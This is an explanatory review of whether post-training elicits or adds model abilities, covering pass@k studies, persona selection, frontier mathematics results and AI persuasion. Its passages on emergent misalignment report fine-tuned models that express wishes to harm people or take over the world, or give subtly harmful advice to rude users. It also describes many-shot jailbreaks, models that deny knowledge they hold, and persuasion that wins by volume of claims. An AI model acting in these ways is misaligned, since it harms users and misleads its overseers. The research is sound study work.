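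If a model has the skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning should mostly make those solutions more frequent. Qu calls this amplification, and it covers the cases where pass@k curves meet. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them successfully, the task is composition-limited. Training can then teach something new, as Yuan and colleagues found, provided that the model succeeds often enough to receive some reward. If the model lacks the skills themselves, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs other training first.

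To test the scheme, Qu trained three small models on operations with five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 48215, F gives 82154, and G then gives 12154. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G, and a program checked every step. The models were trained on different material before receiving the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

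| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

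The three models that had practised both operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but two of them never combined the operations successfully and learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, although it had also failed all 150 test problems beforehand. According to its training records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It learned from these rare successes and went on to solve about half of the test problems.

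When the models initially solved some problems but not many, training raised both their first-attempt scores and the number of problems they could solve within 64 attempts. When they already solved most problems, training mainly made them more reliable. Qwen3-1.7B, after the most practice, went from 75% to 99% on the first attempt but had much less room to improve within 64 attempts. The same algorithm on the same task can therefore produce either of the results researchers have been arguing about.

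The evidence for measuring primitives separately is weaker. Models that had practised F and then 300 combined examples used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, so a separate test of G would have missed the skill. Qu accepts that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage predicts anything that effective support doesn't. Practising G separately did help in one respect, since 100 combined examples were then enough to make reinforcement learning work in all three models, whereas they weren't enough in any model without that practice.

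These models are small, their task is artificial, and real mathematics has no agreed list of primitives. Qu also doesn't offer a principled way to set the thresholds between the cases, so it would be easy to sort earlier studies into them after seeing the results. A better test would be to measure a model first and then predict what training will do, as Qu proposes.

The scheme makes the FAR AI commenter's argument conditional. RLHF should elicit an ability if the base model already shows it occasionally and the reward model recognises it. If the ability requires combining known skills in a new way, reinforcement learning may have to teach the combination, which could take the long training that worried Gleave.

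### Lucky guesses and what the base model had read

Pass@k can make a base model look more capable than it is, because wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses, with every number equally likely, would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Language models don't guess evenly, but the more their answers vary, the more chances they have to be right by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, and the trained model gave 8.0. Some of the base model's recovery at large k may therefore be luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by examining the reasoning in a sample of the correct answers, and Qu recommends doing the same. Qu's own task largely avoids the problem because an answer counts only if every step is right.

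A base model's pre-training data may also have included the test problems and their solutions, so what looks like a latent ability could be memorisation. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of problems from AIME 2022 and 2023 from their RLVR data, but this didn't change the data Qwen3 had already been trained on. Their results show no obvious sign of memorised answers. Within 256 attempts, the 4B base model solved about 60% of the problems from 2022 and 2023 and 64% of those from 2024 and 2025, although the older ones had been online for longer. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the years may differ in difficulty.

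Text written by other language models is the hardest confound to remove. Zhang and colleagues describe "Alright" as an opening cue from Qwen3's training data. This single word could plausibly help as much as it did if many careful solutions in that data began with it, and models trained to reason often begin that way. Qwen3's pre-training might then have had some of the same effect as fine-tuning on solutions. That would also help explain why the curves met in Zhang and colleagues' study while pass@32 rose in Bansal and colleagues' study, even though both applied RLVR directly to the base model. Bansal and colleagues' model was also pre-trained on more than ordinary prose. About a fifth of its pre-training text was mathematics, and the mixture included FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions.

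The commenter's argument was about predicting people. If a base model was trained on solutions from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, some of the abilities that later training elicits came from that earlier reinforcement learning. So even if a comparison before and after RLVR shows that the base model already had an ability, the model may not have acquired it by predicting people.

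## Evidence from inside the model on personas

Sampling a model's answers before and after post-training shows what it can produce, but not whether the answers come from a character. The FAR AI commenter thought they did, and that RLHF elicited that character. Researchers can test this more directly by finding how a network represents characters, then altering those representations to see whether its behaviour changes.

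### The persona selection model

The idea is older than most of the evidence for it. The pseudonymous writer janus, in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, described GPT as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) don't claim the idea as their own in *The Persona Selection Model*, but they state it more formally and collect the evidence for it.

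In their account, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, because predicting a forum post or a politician's speech takes some model of the speaker. The personas include fictional characters and AIs as well as real people. Post-training then supplies evidence about one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes. When a training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

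P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

Personas that would probably have given the answer gain weight relative to the others. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the text of a conversation can shift the Assistant's character further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts show the model a long series of exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, which is strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

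The hypothesis is weaker than the commenter's claim in that it allows post-training to teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, and Marks and colleagues say the model learns it in post-training as something the Assistant knows. They also accept that models sometimes drop out of character or simulate the Assistant badly. Even conclusive evidence for persona selection would therefore not settle whether RLHF adds skill.

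### Narrow training that changes the whole character

In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to slip security flaws into code, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. When the group later trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The original models did not behave this way, so the fine-tuning caused these changes.

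One explanation is persona selection, in which the model infers what sort of person would write such things. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent helper, 9% to it being a careless programmer and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that these characters put an unrequested flaw into 0.1%, 5% and 50% of their answers, respectively.

| Character | At first | After one flawed answer | After two |
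|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 90% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 48% | 92% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the probabilities would hardly have changed. This is consistent with experiments on inoculation prompting. When researchers add such a request to the training prompts, the model learns from the same insecure code but does not become broadly misaligned.

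One reader of the post objected that the hypothesis could have explained the opposite result equally well. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so if the models had stayed harmless, its supporters could have said that insecure code is a sign of carelessness. The reader thought surprising predictions made in advance would be much better evidence. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. Every short completion contains a flaw, and about a sixth of them give all users full access to a file for no apparent reason. The table shows that a character who is only sometimes careless soon becomes an unlikely source of flaws in every answer.

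Bayes' rule is also a poor guide to the size of the change, though it gives the direction. After thousands of flawed examples, the arithmetic would put almost all the probability on malice, but broadly malicious answers remained fairly rare in the fine-tuned models.

Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Du and colleagues used to separate a model's activity into features. Several features became more active in the misaligned versions. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Strengthening this feature raised the rate of misaligned behaviour and weakening it lowered the rate, so the feature helps cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened a type of character that the model could already write.

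### Characters as directions in a network

A network's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait often corresponds to a direction in that space. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for evil, sycophancy and making things up, and called them persona vectors. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activity produced the trait, which is evidence that activity along that direction causes it. Prompts and fine-tuning that changed a model's character moved its activity along these directions.

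In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped many characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. They gave each role a position by averaging the model's internal activity over the answers that were sufficiently in character. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

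The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. When a model answered as itself, its activity lay almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity in these answers minus the average across the roles, and used it in several tests.

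| Test | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing activity away from the Assistant while the model plays a role | The model more often claims to be the character. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo | Causal |
| Pushing activity towards the Assistant when a prompt sets up a harmful character | Fewer harmful answers | Causal |
| Pushing the activity of base models towards the Assistant | More completions of "My job is to" describe helping professions such as therapy, and fewer describe a religious purpose | Causal |
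| Following activity through long conversations | Coding keeps the model near the Assistant, while talk about emotional troubles or AI consciousness goes with a drift away | Correlation |
| Comparing a model's position in one answer with harm in the next | Harmful answers are more common further from the Assistant (r = 0.39 to 0.52) | Correlation |

The result for base models matters most to the commenter's argument. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and applied it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as assistants. This made the base models more likely to produce characters who were helpful human professionals. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from characters the base models had already learned, and added other associations, such as being an AI.

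Other features carry over as well. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually works on the post-trained version too. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, mostly related to behaviour such as refusing requests or responding to false information. They warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret, in which case such studies would miss much of what is new. The small share of new features is also weak evidence about skill, because a model could learn to solve harder problems by combining old features in new ways.

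Characters account for only part of what happens inside a model. In ordinary chats, the directions that separated the roles explained 19% to 34% of the variation in the three models' activity. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

### Traits picked up from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model's Assistant can pick up traits from story characters who only resemble it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained on stories without harmful advice gave it in 0.9% of conversations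 with rude users.

Kimi-K2.6 also picked up preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, the adviser gives good help with spreadsheets, but the narration suggests dislike through details such as fingers pausing over the keys. After training on these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time. After training on stories that suggested enjoyment instead, it chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time.

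To find out which characters had the most influence, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive advisers different quirks. Whenever they were told not to do something, helpful advisers began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the quirks swapped. Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful advisers' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive advisers' in about 10%. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

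The same method showed that the Assistant was more likely to adopt the quirks of advisers from elite universities, a tendency nobody had deliberately trained into it. The researchers wrote stories in which a university's name appeared on cups, sweatshirts and diplomas, and varied the name. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of advisers from elite universities, such as Yale, in 49.6% of conversations, and that of advisers from less prestigious ones in 21.7%. The stories were otherwise alike, so the name caused the difference.

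These results are all causal, but they only partly fit the persona selection model. They support the idea that a model represents the Assistant much as it represents human characters. But a story about two people is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and hardly anyone in the pre-training text starts talking about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which the model learns that a certain internal state leads to a certain behaviour and repeats that behaviour whenever a similar state recurs. On this account, fine-tuning can attach an arbitrary new habit to a type of character, not just select a character.

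Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give models the right character from the start. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about 10% of the pre-training documents for models of up to 3 billion parameters. All the models then received the same fine-tuning. In moral dilemmas, models that had seen reflections throughout pre-training put truthfulness and justice first, while those that had seen them only near the end, or never, put learning and creativity first.

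Minder and colleagues also removed every example that cited certain principles from the fine-tuning data. Models with reflections throughout pre-training still cited the missing principles about a fifth as often as usual, while models without reflections never did. The researchers conclude that post-training determines which persona the Assistant becomes, but cannot install values that pre-training did not teach. That conclusion is strong for evidence from small models and one kind of fine-tuning. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and the researchers leave open whether the persona would survive it.

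### Whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour

Marks and colleagues do not claim that understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything a model does, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other, the network has no aims and runs the character like an operating system. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might change character whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of its characters cared about engagement.

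One of their experiments tests whether a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, and let the model complete the user's sentence. In one example, the model completed the sentence with the coin choosing the preferred task 88% of the time and the other task 1%. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the base model typically stayed close to even odds.

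Pure prediction gives no reason to expect a user's coin to favour the Assistant, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The experiment doesn't show whether the network acquired the preference itself or the Assistant's traits spread to the other characters it writes. Marks and colleagues think the result counts against the most extreme version of the operating-system view but does little to decide between the rest.

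### How much of a gain selection can explain

Nearly all of this evidence concerns manner, preferences and values, while the commenter's conclusion was about ability. The exact solution for RLHF makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose that the reference model is a mixture of personas, in which persona i has the weight w_i and gives answer y with probability p_i(y|x). Putting this mixture into the solution gives

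new weight of persona i ∝ w_i · Z_i
new answers of persona i = p_i(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z_i

where Z_i is the average of e^(r/β) over the persona's old answers. RLHF therefore does two things. It gives more weight to personas whose answers score well, which is persona selection, and it also changes how each persona answers.

Suppose an expert persona has a weight of 20% and is right 90% of the time, while a lay persona has a weight of 80% and is right 30% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores right answers high enough to multiply their probability relative to wrong ones by five.

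| | Expert's weight | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20% | 42% |
| If only the weights change | 34% | 51% |
| If the weights and the answers both change | 34% | 78% |

Selection accounts for only 9 of the 36 points gained. Selection alone could never raise the total above 90%, the expert persona's original accuracy. After the full change, the expert persona is right 98% of the time, because the reward also removed most of its remaining mistakes.

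Selection has a much larger effect when a trait shows in every answer. If one persona answers ten such questions in a row and the rewards add up, the expert's weight goes from 20% to over 99%. Politeness and honesty show in almost any conversation, so thousands of training examples all favour the same personas, whereas skill at one kind of problem shows only in problems of that kind. Selection should therefore explain changes in character better than gains in a particular skill, as the evidence so far suggests.

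### Personas that hold knowledge back

A persona can keep a model from using information it has learned. The model trained on archaic bird names had presumably retained the fact that the United States has 50 states, since its new training data had nothing to do with the subject. The model trained on sabotage stories used the same weights to give good advice to polite users and harmful advice to some rude ones. In both cases, the experiments changed the model's persona, and that change made the answers worse.

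Human-like emotions may have a similar effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse at those times, though difficulties in the game could have caused both the panic and the worse reasoning and decisions. Claude models also express emotions, such as distress at repeated harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward this. They think both models probably use such language because they predict how a person in the Assistant's position would feel.

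There is also evidence that a model can represent information that does not appear in its output. In Claude Opus 4.5, one feature is active both when the model fails to reveal information it has and in stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. Burns and colleagues' classifier could extract correct answers from the activity of a base model that had not been fine-tuned to give them.

A model might even deny knowing something without simulating a liar. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for that subject. Bob's denial would be honest, even though the model would still contain everything Alice knows.

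Ordinary competence can be hidden in the same way. A base model trained on a lot of good and bad code may be able to write excellent programs but often write mediocre ones, because those are more probable. In that case, training it to write good code brings out a skill it already had. A model predicting an ordinary expert must also predict the expert's limits, so a more capable persona should give better answers.

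How firmly a persona holds a model back varies, though, since chatbots told to play weak students often answered correctly anyway.

### Personas more able than any author

Recovering hidden knowledge makes a model better than the persona it was writing as. It is harder to find a persona more able than everyone who wrote the training text. Fiction has many superhuman intellects, but the writers who created them could describe them only from the outside.

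A persona also cannot do what the network cannot compute. Marks and colleagues compare the model to a novelist whose character states that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed the mistake. They attribute many odd chatbot errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in a word, to the second kind of failure. The Assistant is supposed to be good at arithmetic, but the network generating its text gets the arithmetic wrong. A model's performance is therefore limited by the persona's ability or the network's, whichever is lower, and selecting a more capable persona raises only the first limit.

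The stories about universities hint at how capable a person the Assistant resembles after post-training. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the Assistant may resemble graduates of elite universities merely because it knows a lot about technical subjects, or because representing it this way improved its performance in post-training. If the second is right, rewards for good answers have favoured a more capable kind of person. But a well-educated generalist is still far less capable than the best experts in any field.

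Lu and colleagues measured persona and ability together. They kept models close to the Assistant by limiting how far their activity could move along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 10, the limit raises a value of 7 to 10 and leaves a value of 12 unchanged. On prompts meant to turn Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B into harmful characters, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following or emotional intelligence.

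The models' character and skill were therefore separable to a considerable degree, although the researchers chose the best setting after comparing many on the same tests. The values of Minder and colleagues' models also changed a great deal while their general abilities stayed roughly constant. Neither study tried to create a persona better at mathematics than the Assistant, so neither rules out that such a persona is possible.

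### What longer reinforcement learning might add

Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman skill in a system that has no personas to select from. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from a random network and surpassed the best humans at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. A language model, by contrast, starts with many personas, and Marks and colleagues think training tends to reuse them because that is the easiest way to fit the data. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same bones into arms, wings and flippers.

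Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training does more than elicit existing abilities. In one study, models had difficulty learning encryption schemes that were rare in pre-training data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to create more opportunities for behaviour that no persona explains, which would weaken the case for treating post-training as elicitation. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression is that the persona selection model got no worse at predicting how assistants behave. They don't report measuring this, and a model's character could stay familiar even if its skills far exceeded those of anyone in the data.

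A commenter discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected reinforcement learning to distort the existing Assistant rather than replace it. In the scenario, long training on difficult tasks gradually changes what the Assistant means by honesty and how much weight it gives to finishing the job. The commenter thought the distinction between the Assistant and the network would break down as training made the model less like a text predictor. On this view, the Assistant would keep its name and some of its manner but no longer resemble anyone in the pre-training text, and its abilities would come more from practising tasks than from learning to predict people.

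## What the training of frontier models shows about reaching superhuman ability

Practising tasks became a much larger part of training in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first of its reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use this chain of thought productively. Its results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

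Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, from October 2026, describes OpenAI's delight five years earlier when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems. Children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60%. Models have since solved problems that professional mathematicians could not.

If the FAR AI commenter was right that using RLHF to elicit a base model's abilities is enough, a sufficiently large base model should reach superhuman ability without long training on checkable tasks.

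### A very large model without reasoning training

OpenAI came close to testing this in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as a step forward in scaling up pre-training. OpenAI post-trained it with fine-tuning, RLHF and some new supervision techniques, but it does not generate reasoning before it answers. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts estimated it might have as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters.

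OpenAI scored it against GPT-4o, an earlier model with similar post-training, and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model set to think at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
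| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling up evidently helped even in mathematics. Its gain over GPT-4o was about two-thirds as large as o3-mini's in science, but only about a third as large in competition mathematics and a quarter as large on SWE-bench Verified. Although o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on those three tests, it came last on the freelance jobs.

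GPT-4.5 did best on questions that call for knowledge. It correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. Testers also preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of request. A model that learned to predict an enormous amount of text and then to please raters should have these strengths.

OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" in the model's system card, a report on its safety tests. GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time, and placed its overall performance between GPT-4o's and o1's.

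This is only a rough natural experiment, because the models differ in size and pre-training as well as in reinforcement learning. The scores also reflect both what o3-mini learned in training and the benefit of thinking longer about each question. GPT-4.5 isn't a pure case of pre-training followed by RLHF either, since OpenAI trained it partly on data derived from smaller models. If any of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 gained something indirectly from their reinforcement learning.

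Pairs of models with the same design and size allow a closer comparison. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with thinking scored 144.8, and the version without it scored 139.0. The best non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so each gap equals roughly a year of that progress. These comparisons don't separate the effects of training from those of thinking time.

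### Faster progress since 2024

Progress on the index sped up around the time companies adopted reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

The dates alone don't show what caused this. April 2024 is five months before the first version of o1 came out, and the best non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster. Their top score rose 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. The older scores are uncertain by several points, so the difference could be partly noise, but it suggests that long reasoning wasn't the only cause. The adoption of RLHF probably doesn't explain the faster improvement, because OpenAI had already used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022.

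Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures out of four. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after an initial jump. But within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer and had models write out their reasoning.

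The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can supply the reward. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. We would expect this pattern if training on checkable tasks caused the acceleration. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

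It would help to know how much computing power goes into each stage of training. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 describes pre-training and reasoning as complementary ways to improve models, but gives no figures for either.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

A model can beat most mathematicians on a test without solving anything that people couldn't. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems in its *FrontierMath* collection that were designed so that only top human experts could solve them. A high score on FrontierMath can put a model ahead of any individual mathematician, since nobody is an expert in every field it covers. But somebody already knew the answers, and a program can check them, so these problems closely resemble the ones developers use for RLVR.

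Open problems are a harder test. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of them, and Google DeepMind tried its AlphaProof Nexus system on 353. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the system solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars each. The system writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step, and uses the errors Lean finds to try again. Adamczewski and Bloom, who created a benchmark based on Erdős's problems, point out that the nine were formal statements from seven problems, and that only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved.

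AlphaProof Nexus uses a theorem prover trained with reinforcement learning in some stages of its search. DeepMind's researchers later gave the nine statements to a simpler agent that alternates between a language model and Lean. It also solved all nine, so the specialised prover wasn't essential, though it made the hardest proofs cheaper to find.

Lean also makes rare successes usable. If a model finds a proof in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and Lean can pick it out. With such a checker, a model can reach a superhuman result even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

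*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none.

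Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source. Many came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of its new results from a single prompt.

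These results compare AI with everyone who had tried the problems and failed, so how impressive they are depends on how hard those people had tried. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. AI has since solved three that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers, which he calls a watershed.

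Companies also choose which successes to announce. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the number of failures, what they cost or how much human guidance the model had. Lean confirmed the published proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still had to check that each formal statement matched the open problem.

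In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found working with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. The proof doesn't show that Claude alone is better than the best mathematicians, since one of them worked on it too. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and others are still checking it.

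Human ratings can't account for the correctness of these proofs. Nobody could have compared two 17-million-line proofs and picked the better one, and few raters could reliably spot a correct solution to a famous open problem. Checkable rewards are a much more likely source of the skill, because developers can use them to train models on far more mathematics than people could judge. Feedback from Lean during the search adds to that skill.

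Prediction probably supplied much of the material. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous one. A model that has learned from far more papers than any mathematician could read has an obvious advantage here. It is unclear whether the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis goes beyond combining or adjusting existing ideas. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Mathematicians are still studying how Alpöge's proof works.

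### Persuading people better than experts can

Persuasion is a useful contrast because no program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), either an AI or a human tried to persuade people about British political issues in text conversations. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

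| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders in these rounds beat the AI's average by a statistically significant margin.

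The AI also raised more money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

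This is the closest of the 2026 results to what the commenter expected. The researchers prompted general-purpose models to persuade by giving information, and that was enough to outperform experts. Pre-training could have supplied the facts, and RLHF may have helped by rewarding long, informative answers. The models included ChatGPT-4o, which doesn't use long reasoning, and newer models trained with much more reinforcement learning, so the pooled result doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed.

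This superhuman ability is also limited. When the AI had to write at a human pace, it was about as persuasive as the best human group, as we might expect of a model that had learned from skilled writers. It was superhuman because of how much it could say. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is worrying for RLHF because a policy might win raters over in the same way.

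### Where the ceiling might be

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believe that human judgment holds models back. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they object to training in which an expert judges an action before seeing its consequences. They write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", in a passage quoted by *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). For example, a chess teacher who marks each move before seeing how the game ends may mark a sacrifice that wins ten moves later as a blunder, so the pupil learns never to play it. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions instead. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated in April 2026 that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models.

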